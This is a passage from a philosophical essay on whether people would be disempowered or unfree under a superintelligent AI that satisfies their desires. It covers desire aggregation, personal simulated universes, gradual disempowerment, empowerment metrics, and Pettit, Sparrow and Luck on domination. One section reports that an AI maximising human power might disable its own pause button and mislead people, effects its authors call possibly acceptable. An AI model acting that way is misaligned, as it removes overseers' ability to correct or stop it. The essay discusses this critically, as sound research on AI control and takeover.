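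The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. Suppose a million people would each gain 1 point if a minority village of a thousand were gone, and each villager would lose 500 points. The total gain would be 1,000,000 points and the total loss 500,000, so an AI that simply added up desires would clear the village. R. M. Hare defended adding up desires by arguing that no real bigots have strong enough desires for it to give such results. But as Chang points out, the desires don't have to be strong if enough people share them. An AI that served billions of people could easily meet a case like this.

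Dworkin thought that including external preferences was double counting, because how well people did would then depend partly on how much others liked them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out is undercounting, since it ignores something the people who hold them care about. Chang thinks the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin needed to prove. In Chang's view, the better reason for ignoring a bigot's preference is that it denies others the equal concern that justifies counting everyone's preferences.

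If external preferences are left out, Lewd reads the book, Prude doesn't, and every desire that still counts is satisfied. But the rule also excludes many desires that seem admirable. Dworkin would ignore even an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang observes that a planner who took the rule literally would push the ascetic to consume more and try to reduce the efforts of environmentalists who recycle out of conviction.

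The economist John Harsanyi once proposed excluding moral preferences and antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy and malice, but counting altruistic ones. This would protect the village from malice. But most people's kindness favours their family and friends over strangers, so how well people did would still depend partly on how much others liked them. Chang instead proposes respecting people's moral views about how to live their own lives, but not about how others should live, so an environmentalist may recycle but can't insist that the neighbours do.

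Chang's version seems the most suitable for an AI that serves everyone. Ignoring people's desires about others often does little harm, because those others have desires of their own. If the AI ignores a mother's wish for her son to be happy, it still counts the son's own wish to be happy. But when people care about something that has no desires, such as an ancient forest or a dying language, no other desire replaces the ones the AI ignores. The rule also doesn't help Mara and Jonas or Tom, because their desires are about their own lives.

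### A separate universe for each person

An AI might avoid having to decide whose desires give way by keeping people apart. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving each person a simulated world that constantly adjusts to that person's values. Yampolskiy regards combining everyone's values as the hardest part of value alignment, and separate worlds would make it unnecessary. People could live in their worlds as software, or keep their bodies and experience a perfectly realistic simulation while robots looked after them. They could undo actions they regretted, visit one another's worlds, or share a world and separate later if they wished.

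In such a universe a person could be a king or a slave and face as much danger as they liked. The other inhabitants might be what philosophers call zombies, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Yampolskiy argues that the arrangement is better for everyone except those who want others to have less of what they value. That seems too optimistic, because many desires involve particular people but no ill will towards them.

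| What the person wants | What the simulated universe provides | Does the desire come true? |
|---|---|---|
| To live alone by a lake | A simulated lake | Yes, unless the lake has to be real |
| To be the world's best violinist | Simulated rivals who play worse | Only if beating them is enough |
| Anna's love | A figure who looks and talks like Anna | No |
| That Lewd not read the book | A figure of Lewd who never reads it | No, because the real Lewd is free to read it |
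| To make someone suffer | A figure who seems to suffer | Only if the appearance of suffering is enough |

Separate universes resolve conflicts over space and taste, and some over cruelty, since a man who only wants to act out his revenge can do so without hurting anyone. But they only hide the conflict between Prude and Lewd, because Lewd may still be reading where Prude can't see it.

The AI could fill the universes with conscious people instead of zombies. Tom's companion might then really love him, though she still wouldn't be Anna. But conscious people have desires too, and the AI would have to satisfy those desires. Jonas's new rivals might want to beat him, and the cruel man's victims would want to escape.

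Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be better for people to forget that they are in a simulation, because they might otherwise come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. That would make his proposal a more extreme version of the deceived case, in which people are wrong about who is in charge but their friends are real. In a personal universe, Tom could spend his whole life believing that Anna loved him when she had never thought of him again. He would feel satisfied even though his desire was unfulfilled.

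People who remembered that they were in a simulation would avoid this deception but would know what they were missing. They could share a universe with real friends, but then their disagreements would return and, as Yampolskiy accepts, the shared world would suit each of them less well. The proposal also leaves a superintelligence in charge of the physical world and of allocating resources to the universes. A person could rule a simulated galaxy and still have no say over the machine that runs it.

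### Desires about how things come about

Some desires include how they should be fulfilled. A climber who wants to reach a summit by her own efforts doesn't get what she wants if the AI flies her there. *Book Review*, a discussion of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers machines that could make people feel their lives were full of meaning. Some people will see this as cheating and demand another solution, and there won't be "a full utopia until those people are satisfied too".

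The AI can satisfy the climber by leaving her alone. A nurse who wants her patients to need her is harder to satisfy. If some patients would rather have a human nurse, she has what she wants. But if they only want to get well and the AI could cure them at once, it can make her necessary only by leaving them ill, which sacrifices their desires to hers. It could also pretend to have no cure, but then her patients would only seem to need her.

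A desire to govern together with others requires even more, because other people have to take part and the group's joint decision has to settle the matter. A citizens' assembly whose decisions the AI treats only as advice doesn't fulfil this desire, even if the AI always follows the advice.

### Whether the base case contradicts itself

The desire to govern together leads to an argument that the description of the base case is inconsistent:

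1. Many people most deeply want self-rule, meaning that human beings jointly have the final say over how their society is run.
2. In the base case, no human can overrule, correct or remove the AI, so human beings don't have the final say.
3. So in the base case, the AI doesn't give these people what they most deeply want.
4. But by definition, the AI in the base case reliably gives people what they most deeply want.
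5. So there can be no base case in a world that contains such people.

The exception for desires that are logically impossible to meet doesn't immediately help. Self-rule is logically incompatible with an AI that nobody can overrule, but it is possible without one. People in the removable case have self-rule, and their AI is just as capable.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Plenty of people never vote, and someone can value democracy without wanting it more than anything else. But the word "many" isn't essential to the premise. The AI is supposed to serve everyone, so even a small group who most deeply wanted self-rule would cause the contradiction. An AI that followed Dworkin's rule might discount their desire because it is partly about how other people live. The contradiction would then disappear, but only because the AI no longer aimed to give these people what they most deeply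 wanted.

One reply is that people want self-rule only as a means. Human rulers have often been cruel or incompetent, so people want the power to remove them. If the AI is certain never to be either, it already provides everything that self-rule was for. The reply is probably right about many people. To test whether it is right about a particular person, we can ask her to choose between the base case and the removable case, assuming the AI will serve her equally well in both. If she still prefers the removable case, she doesn't want self-rule merely as protection. She may value freedom for itself, or want to share in running her society as a parent wants to raise his own child, even if a nanny would do it just as well. The reply means that the argument applies to fewer people, but it gives no reason to think that it applies to no one.

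The desire for self-rule might also not survive reflection. People who understood how badly humans govern might be glad to stop. That would be a good reply to someone who wants self-rule because she overestimates human wisdom, but a weaker one to someone who already knows that people will make worse decisions and wants them to decide anyway. Nobody knows how many people of each kind there would be after full reflection. The AI in the base case would have to predict what people would want, and if it wrongly predicted that they would give up self-rule, nobody could correct it. If the desire faded after centuries of rule by the AI, people might have adapted to being ruled rather than changed their minds through reflection.

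The most promising reply is that the AI could give people who want self-rule a country, or a planet, and promise never to interfere. This might fully satisfy people who only want to run their own community, much as the minority in Banks's Culture splits away instead of joining a war. But the AI could still break its promise, so these people would govern themselves only because it let them. To give them the final say, the AI would have to give up its power to interfere, and the base case would no longer hold in their territory.

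Others want humanity as a whole to govern itself, and a separate country doesn't give them that. The AI could give everyone the final say, but that would turn the base case into the removable case. If it gave the final say only to the people who wanted it, they would rule over everyone else, as the owners do in the owned case. The AI can therefore satisfy the desire for local independence by stepping back, but it can't satisfy the desire for a final say without ending the base case.

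The removable case also faces a similar difficulty. Suppose an elected government murdered a woman's family, and she most deeply wants no human majority ever to hold such power again. She can't have this if people acting together can remove the AI. Her desire conflicts with the desire for self-rule as directly as Mara's conflicts with Jonas's, so no AI can satisfy both. If some people share her desire and others want self-rule, the exception for conflicting desires applies after all, and the base case is consistent as long as those who want self-rule give way. Someone who prefers the base case would then have to explain why those people should give way rather than people like her.

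## What it means for humanity to be disempowered

In the base case, a woman who wants humans to have the final say can't have that, but she can have nearly everything else she wants. She can live where she likes, learn any language and recover from any illness. Some people would call her disempowered because humans don't have the final say, while others would call her the most powerful kind of human who has ever lived because she can do so much of what she wants.

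### Power over people and power to do things

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) starts by distinguishing power over others from power to do things. One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to do things is the capacity to act in a broad range of ways.

One party can gain the capacity to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do much more than before, but so can the patients. Bales uses this example against the argument that AI must disempower us because whenever one party gains power, another loses it. That premise is true of illegitimate power over people. But people usually predict that AI will gain the capacity to do things, so the argument switches from one meaning of "power" to the other.

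Even power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent to this, and it improves their skills and helps their careers. Bales mostly leaves open what makes such power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without regard to those interests.

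Bales then distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

- **Domination** is being subject to illegitimate power. The holder need not use it. For the test cases, the relevant power is an uncontrolled power to interfere in people's choices.
- **Incapacitation** is losing the ability to build a good life day to day, for example by finding food, shelter and friends.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

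In another of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People might live well and govern their own planet, yet have no say in most of what happens in the galaxy. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement but accepts that some would not call it disempowerment, since humanity could still flourish. He thinks the choice of word depends partly on whether the outcome is bad, which may depend on what the AI systems do with the galaxy. The judgment may also depend on whether the AI systems already exist. If they did, and they had moral status and outnumbered us, their greater influence might be just, but that wouldn't make it wise to create them.

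### The three senses in the four test cases

Bales assumes that the AI systems don't care about human flourishing, so he doesn't discuss a full-satisfaction scenario. His distinctions still apply to one.

| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Yes, by the AI | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Removable case | Not by the AI | Not necessarily | No |
| Owned case | Yes, by the owners | Not necessarily | Not of humanity as a whole, but of nearly everyone in it |
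| Deceived case | Yes, by the AI | Partly, for people whose plans depend on who rules | Yes, without their knowing it |

The entries for domination are the most open to dispute. Someone who sees the AI as a coach could say its power is legitimate because the AI uses it for people's benefit. But players can leave a team, and nobody in the base case can escape the AI's power. Whether a kind ruler's power makes people unfree is a separate question.

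Nobody in the scenario lacks food or friends, but some people could still be incapacitated if they lost the ability to decide for themselves, as Krook fears. This doesn't have to happen, because the AI would hold back for anyone who deeply wanted to manage their own life.

The owned case shows a limit of disenfranchisement as a concept. Bales defines it by the influence of humans as a species, so humanity would not be disenfranchised even if civilisation followed the whims of one dictator and almost everyone alive had as little say as in the base case.

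In the base case, people have a high capacity to live well but no influence over civilisation's direction, so the two sides often talk past each other. An enthusiast points out that people can do more than any past emperor could, while Teslo complains that they no longer control where civilisation is going. Both descriptions are accurate, and making people still more capable would not answer Teslo's complaint.

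Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree with Teslo about what "disempowered" means. They hold that humanity could be permanently disempowered while it survived and prospered. Their test is whether people can challenge important decisions, change what AI systems aim at and revise the arrangements that govern them. People can meet this test without supervising every action or understanding every machine, even if they hand over a great deal of work. They fail it only when they have permanently lost any realistic way to get their influence back. People would therefore be disempowered in the base case but not in the removable case, even if the AI did exactly the same work in both. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that people can keep formal authority after losing real influence, as they do in the deceived case.

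### How people could lose power without a takeover

The four cases describe arrangements already in place, whereas Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people might lose power without any AI system seizing it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. Second, these systems can't work without people, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people to function.

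In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. An office worker can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns a wage. If AI did all of these jobs better and more cheaply, a firm that kept its human staff would lose business to firms that didn't. Workers would lose their wages, and companies would cater to whoever still had money.

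States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also answer less to its citizens. Its police and army could also be machines, so it would no longer have to consider that human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

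Culture has depended on people in a different way, because beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. This limited how harmful a culture could become. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced and spread most ideas, because an ideology could thrive while its human followers did badly. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this loss is the hardest to notice. People can recognise that they have lost a job or a vote, but they would judge a change in culture by preferences that culture itself had formed. The AI that talked Lena out of wanting her lake could do the same to a whole society without anyone feeling that something had gone wrong.

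Trying to fix one system can weaken another. If people lose their wages because of AI, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But this would make people more dependent on a government that had less need of their taxes.

Humans could start losing power before AI systems replace anyone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If people on these teams let the assistant's values displace their own, and the teams still win because they are faster, a growing share of work will express values that the people producing it don't hold.

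Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. The researchers compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food, because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably.

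### Whether gradual disempowerment could lead to the base case

People living through relative disempowerment could find it much like the base case, with rising comfort and nothing important left to decide. But the mechanism explains only how people could lose the power to overrule AI, not why AI would go on serving them. It also removes one of the reasons institutions serve people now.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources. One grows by 10 per cent a year, and the other by 9 per cent because it spends a tenth of its gains on people. The first is about two and a half times as large after a century, and more than nine thousand times as large after a thousand years. The AI in the full-satisfaction scenario has no rivals, so it can be generous forever without falling behind. Gradual disempowerment could produce the base case only if the systems that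 ended up with power cared about people and found a way to stop competing.

The mechanism threatens the removable case more directly. That case could turn into the base case without anyone voting for it, because people could keep the legal right to remove the AI after losing the engineers who understood it and the officials who could run a country without it.

### Criticism of the mechanism

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. People who lose their wages can still own companies and AI systems and collect the profits. If AI systems earned wages too, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and could ask truthful superintelligent advisers whether they were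 about to lose control. The essay guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

If that is right, the process leads towards the owned case, but the owners may not want everyone to be well served. The argument is persuasive about what the powerful would want, but less persuasive about whether they could get it, because people can own something on paper without controlling it. The British king still has taxes collected and an army kept in his name, but he decides very little about either. However, English kings lost their power partly through a civil war and an execution, so the example gives little support to the idea that rulers would fail to notice that they were losing power.

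The essay also describes a version it presents as more plausible, in which people gain an advantage by using slightly misaligned AI systems and adopt beliefs that excuse this. They decide that an AI is entitled to its own projects, stop caring about what happens in twenty years, and prefer assistants that play down the danger.

It also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every delegated decision as a loss, but it addresses only how good the decisions are. In the removable case, people could delegate just as many decisions and still take back control.

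Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) asks when humans were ever in control. Any one person is almost helpless against a united society, but societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. The post expects AI systems in China and America to collude just as rarely, so that checks and balances survive. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on collusion, because a thousand firms can each replace their staff without consulting one another.

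The question about control is harder to answer. Nobody chose the overall direction of the industrial revolution, so humanity may always have been partly disenfranchised. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people still had influence because institutions needed them, even if nobody directed the overall course. But if deliberate joint control is what matters, the removable case would give humanity more of that control than it has ever had. Critics of the base case also can't simply object that it takes away a power we have now.

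Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance. Beliefs about a danger can change what happens. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and fear of AI could similarly provoke mass movements long before AI is able to displace everyone. This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but a weaker one to treating it as a warning, because people can resist only while they still have leverage. Strikes work because employers need workers, and AI would remove that need.

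### Measuring power by what people can bring about

It would be easier to say who is disempowered if we could measure power. In 2005 the researchers Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which borrows from the theory of communication. A telephone line has a high capacity if what the speaker says makes a large difference to what the listener hears. In the same way, a person has high empowerment if her actions can make a large difference to the later state of the world. In symbols, it is

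max<sub>p(a)</sub> I(A; S′)

where A is her action, S′ is the later state, and I is mutual information, the amount that the later state reveals about which action she took. The maximum ranges over all the ways, p(a), in which she might choose among her actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that this maximum is a device for scoring her situation and doesn't predict what she will do.

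The formula becomes simple in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The remaining uncertainty is zero here, because the action determines the result. The uncertainty about the later state is greatest when every state she can reach is equally likely. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows that she can achieve this by picking one action for each reachable state and choosing among those actions with equal probability. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as *Empowerment* (2013) explains.

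Suppose Nadia is in a room with a lamp and a heater, each with its own switch. Each can be on or off, so she can reach four states, and her empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. If the heater breaks, she can still flip both switches but can reach only two states, so her empowerment falls to 1 bit. Extra switches increase her empowerment only if they do something new. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent that has 100 actions but zero empowerment, because all the actions have the same effect.

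Now give Nadia an AI that can grant any of 1,024 different wishes about her room.

| Nadia's situation | States she can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lamp works | 2 | 1 bit |
| The lamp and the heater work | 4 | 2 bits |
| The AI grants any of 1,024 wishes | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| The same, and she alone can also remove the AI | 1,025 | 10.0014 bits |
| The AI provides what she most wants, whatever she does | 1 | 0 bits |

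Empowerment counts the states a person can bring about alone, without weighting them by importance. By this measure, the wish-granting AI makes Nadia five times as empowered as two working switches do, even if it could stop listening to her tomorrow, so people in the base case could be enormously powerful. Because the measure ignores importance, the power to remove the AI adds almost nothing to Nadia's score, and it would add nothing if she could remove the AI only together with other people. The measure therefore gives nearly the same result for the base case and the removable case, although the dispute is largely about the difference between them.

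In the last row, the AI knows that Nadia most wants warmth and soft light, and supplies them no matter what she does, so she is completely satisfied but has no empowerment. Most people probably want their choices to matter, so the AI would have to leave them many real choices. But it would do this because they wanted it, so someone who didn't care whether their choices mattered could end up with an empowerment score of zero.

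Empowerment also describes one person at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an AI assisting one user can reduce a bystander's power. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), plain empowerment doesn't account for the limits of human reasoning or whether people achieve their goals.

### An AI that aims at human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to fill these gaps. They want an AI to increase people's power without guessing what they want. They measure the power of one person as

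W = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> V(g)<sup>ζ</sup>

where V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if she pursued it, and the sum runs over all the goals she might possibly have. If she can choose among k goals and be certain of achieving whichever she picks, her power is log<sub>2</sub> k, so it matches Nadia's first three scores.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so reliable results count for more. If ζ is 2, someone choosing between two certain results has a sum of 2 and a power of 1 bit. Someone choosing between two coin tosses can affect four outcomes but can't guarantee any of them, so the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1 and the power is 0 bits.

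Heitzig and Potham also allow for human mistakes. An AI that maximised plain empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but their AI stops adding options when more would only confuse people. In their model, the best menu has about 19 options when ζ is 2 and the rationality setting is 3. An AI that expects mistakes will also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one minimal example, it asks twice before obeying someone who gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time.

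To combine the power of many people, the AI adds up −1/X for each person, where X is the sum inside that person's logarithm. If someone loses their last choice between two certain results, their X falls from 2 to 1 and their contribution falls from −½ to −1. Anyone else with at least such a choice already contributes −½ or more, and their contribution always stays below 0, so no gain to any one such person can make up for the loss. This prevents the AI from making one powerful person more powerful at a powerless person's expense, though it could still trade one person's last choice for small gains to a great many others who have very little power.

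A test of the idea placed a robot and a person in a small simulated world, where a locked door stood between the person and the place she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know where she wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The objective can also work against human control. If the AI thinks it is very helpful, it may disable its own pause button, because people could achieve less while it was paused. It may also mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helps them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. But an AI that followed this objective could start out as one that people can remove, disable the means of removing it, and count the change as a gain in human power.

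This happens because the formula mainly measures the capacity people lose when they are incapacitated. It could include goals for all of civilisation, such as settling other planets or staying on Earth, but one person among billions has almost no chance of deciding such things alone. To detect disenfranchisement, a measure would have to treat people acting together as an agent with its own powers.

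The objective partly addresses the threat of interference. The AI models people as expecting the worst of anything it hasn't publicly ruled out, so it has a reason to make promises it can't break, which people can plan around better. In the base case, though, no human could enforce such a promise.

### Whether prediction takes away agency

Nadia's score of zero suggests that an AI that already knows what she wants has taken her decisions from her. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* rejects this inference. Its argument resembles compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if the laws of nature determine what they do:

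1. The laws of physics govern everything a person does, yet her actions are still her own.
2. An AI that predicts her actions, or carries them out for her, need not affect her agency any more than physics does.
3. So people don't lose their agency just because such an AI exists.

An earlier essay, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, considers an AI that shows someone a proof of what she is about to do. Suppose it shows Nadia a proof that she will drink tea. She can drink coffee instead, in which case the proof was wrong. The proof becomes the reason for her action only if she is the sort of person who obeys such proofs.

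Philosophers disagree about the first premise, but many accept it. Most objections concern the second. One commenter on the earlier essay points out that someone who puts a kettle on a stove boils the water without directing individual molecules. Likewise, an AI that knows how Nadia responds to every situation, and chooses her situations, can bring about a particular decision even though she makes it herself. When only physics determines her situations, they aren't selected to produce any particular result.

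The author replies that Nadia's agency depends on her still being herself, and that strong enough manipulation replaces her with someone else. To identify which decisions are really hers, the later essay considers all the lives she might have led, except those in which something rewrites her brain or overpowers her judgement. The standard is what she decides in the remaining lives, taken together. If the real AI influenced these hypothetical lives, they would no longer be good evidence of what she would decide.

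This reply clarifies what the AI would have to respect, but it concedes much of the objection. If manipulated decisions don't count as Nadia's, then an AI can leave her with no decisions of her own while she feels normal. Someone also has to decide which influences are too strong. A commenter on the later essay raises a worry much like Krook's, that people will never develop some skills because they defer to the AI. The argument doesn't answer this worry, since it shows only that being predicted or assisted doesn't necessarily take away agency.

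The essays are about individuals, and collective decisions are a harder test. Suppose a village of 1,001 people votes on whether to build a dam, and the AI correctly predicts that 501 will vote for it and 500 against. The prediction takes no power from the villagers, because if one supporter had voted against the dam, it would have lost and the AI would have predicted that. In this case, the comparison with physics works as well for a group as for one person.

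It works less well if the AI is aiming for a particular result. To stop the dam, the AI only has to win over one supporter, perhaps by arranging for her to walk past the orchard that the water would cover. The other 1,000 villagers vote as they would have anyway, and even she acts on a true and relevant fact. The AI has decided the vote, even though nearly every villager, considered individually, has kept their full agency.

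The AI could also skip the vote and work out what the villagers would have decided. On the essay's account, the AI might still be following their legitimate decisions, provided it really consulted how they would decide. But the village's history could go more than one way. In some possible histories, the farmers speak first at the meeting and the villagers approve the dam, while in others the fishermen speak first and the villagers reject it. The AI would have to choose how to combine these histories, and that choice could determine the result.

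A real vote would avoid that problem, but the comparison with physics fails again once the villagers have counted the ballots. The AI in the base case can consider the result and overrule it, which physical laws can't do. The vote is therefore only advice, even if the AI always follows it.

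## Whether people can be free under a kind ruler

Suppose the AI in the base case follows every vote the villagers take, and always will. The villagers are free if freedom means that nobody stops them from doing what they want. But if it means that nobody has the power to stop them at will, they are unfree however well the AI behaves.

### Two ideas of freedom

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called freedom from interference "negative liberty." On this view, a person is unfree to the extent that others prevent her from doing what she could otherwise do. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the usual counterexample of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave has a great deal of negative liberty, but his master could interfere at any moment, and the slave will probably arrange his life to avoid giving him a reason.

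Philip Pettit argues that the slave is unfree because his master dominates him. According to Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, one party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other
2. its power to do so is arbitrary
3. that power covers some of the choices open to the other.

Interference is "arbitrary" here if the powerful party can interfere or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to follow the other people's interests as they see them. Arbitrary power needn't be used randomly or unkindly, so even a considerate master has it. But some interference isn't arbitrary. Pettit mentions an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. If the alcoholic can demand the key back, the friend is interfering on his terms. Similarly, laws can restrict citizens without dominating them, as long as the citizens can challenge the laws and the people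 who make them.

Pettit also offers an "eyeball test" for domination, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A slave who watches his master's moods fails it, and so does the person in Hamilton's example who heaps praise on a belligerent partner to avoid an outburst.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the non-interference view, think it can explain these cases. If the slave must flatter his master to keep him friendly, he can't go to the market without flattering him. He has lost that combination of options, so he has less negative liberty than he seemed to have. Kramer also imagines a gentle giant who is strong enough to take over a community but only wants to live alone in the hills. If there is practically no chance that the giant will interfere, Kramer sees no loss of freedom.

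Like the giant, the AI in the base case will never turn on people, whether or not they flatter it. But the giant is a recluse, while the AI runs people's world. On Kramer's view, that matters to their freedom only if the AI stops them from doing things. Pettit would say that both the giant's neighbours and the villagers are unfree.

### Sparrow's argument against a friendly AI

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly, meaning that it would care about human welfare. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success would not make us free, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument, which relies on Pettit's account of freedom, runs roughly as follows:

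1. People are free only if nobody has arbitrary power to interfere in their choices.
2. Benevolence doesn't remove arbitrary power, because a benevolent ruler could still interfere at will.
3. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can effectively challenge it, and in the end overthrow whoever holds it.
4. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, because it would outwit them.
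5. So people would not be free under a superintelligence, however friendly it was.

Sparrow concludes that we have strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence. In the base case, people can't overthrow the AI, so his argument applies directly. In the removable case they can, so his objection doesn't apply, although he doubts that such a case could exist.

Sparrow sees some merit in the idea of a friendly AI that asks people what they want, listens to their debates and carries out their decisions, since AI can help people achieve their own goals. But he holds that a government's power must be "hostage to reason" in two ways. The government must justify what it does in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced. An AI that consults people meets only the first requirement. If it stopped listening, people could do nothing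 about it.

Another possibility is an AI that never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits, but points out that such an AI could still harm people if it wanted to. To preserve freedom, he says, the AI would have to be unable to act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He isn't sure that an AI with such limits on its desires would count as an agent, or as truly intelligent, and he doubts that we could impose the limits on a superintelligence anyway. Fixing its aims would also fix its idea of our interests, which might come to differ from our own idea of them.

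This concession matters for the full-satisfaction scenario because the AI there never drifts from its aims, and we could add that its design makes drifting impossible. By Sparrow's standard, people in the base case might then be free. Pettit's conditions suggest otherwise, because an AI that can't want to harm people can still act for their good without asking them. The harmless AI therefore still dominates people if freedom requires control. But if a guarantee of good treatment is enough, freedom is a kind of security, which a safe enough ruler could provide.

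Sparrow also applies the eyeball test, and argues that looking into a superintelligence's security cameras would hardly reassure us that it regarded us as equals. He expects people to pander to it, as cats and dogs please their owners for food, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will respond. These effects would mostly be absent from the base case, where everyone knows that the AI will never fail them and pandering gains nothing. But people would still know that they live as they like only because the AI lets them.

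### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. He restates it in four steps:

1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. If so, we should want to live without anything that dominates us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so we should then want there to be none.
4. We should therefore hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

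If we replace the superintelligence with God, the same argument implies that we should not want God to exist. Most believers would reject that conclusion, and so would unbelievers who wish there were a God. They must either find a relevant difference between God and the AI or give up one of the premises.

To avoid disputes about scripture, Luck borrows a minimal conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. This God is all-powerful, all-knowing, and free from irrational influences. Such a being would know which actions were best and have no reason not to do them, so it would be perfectly good. The argument requires only that this God could intervene in the world, even if it never does.

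Luck goes through Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a friendly AI would dominate us and concludes that they all apply to God too.

| What might set God apart from a friendly AI | Luck's answer |
|---|---|
| God is perfectly good | Sparrow holds that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, which would apply to God too |
| God might consult people before acting | People could not overthrow God if he ignored them |
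| God is an agent, whereas an AI with fixed desires might not be | God can't have immoral desires either, and people still regard him as an agent |
| People might stand in a more equal relationship to God | They are even further from being God's equals than an AI's |

Luck therefore rejects the first premise as it stands, and argues that we shouldn't want to be completely free. He asks readers to compare two futures. In both, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to develop technologies that make people decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has, or nearly has, a superintelligence. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops the attack. This AI dominates people, but most of us would agree that its future is the better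 one.

Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have under a ruler who interferes only when it is right to do so. This ruler would count the loss of freedom as a reason not to interfere. The ruler would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child slightly too harshly.

Luck also uses child-rearing as an everyday example of acceptable domination. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power over their children that nobody else controls, because eliminating it would destroy the intimacy and care that children need. Luck concludes that because domination is sometimes permissible, we should object only to being dominated wrongly. He doesn't claim that adults are like children.

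He concludes only that if a friendly superintelligence were the right kind of ruler, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad. He isn't especially confident that it would be the right kind, and he doesn't say that it would be good.

### How far the comparison holds

Luck imagines an alien civilisation advanced enough to interfere with us whenever it likes, but so good that it would do so only when it was right. Luck calls it suspect to hope that no such civilisation exists. The comparison is effective against anyone who thinks unchecked power is so bad that nothing could make up for it, because they would have to hope for this.

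But some people hope that God doesn't exist. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he didn't want there to be a God, because he didn't want the universe to be like that. The comparison gives someone like Nagel no reason to feel differently about AI.

It also matters that nobody appoints God. People can be glad of a power that was there before them without thinking anyone has the right to create one and place it over their neighbours. Luck's argument is about what we should want to exist, so it doesn't settle whether anyone may build such a ruler.

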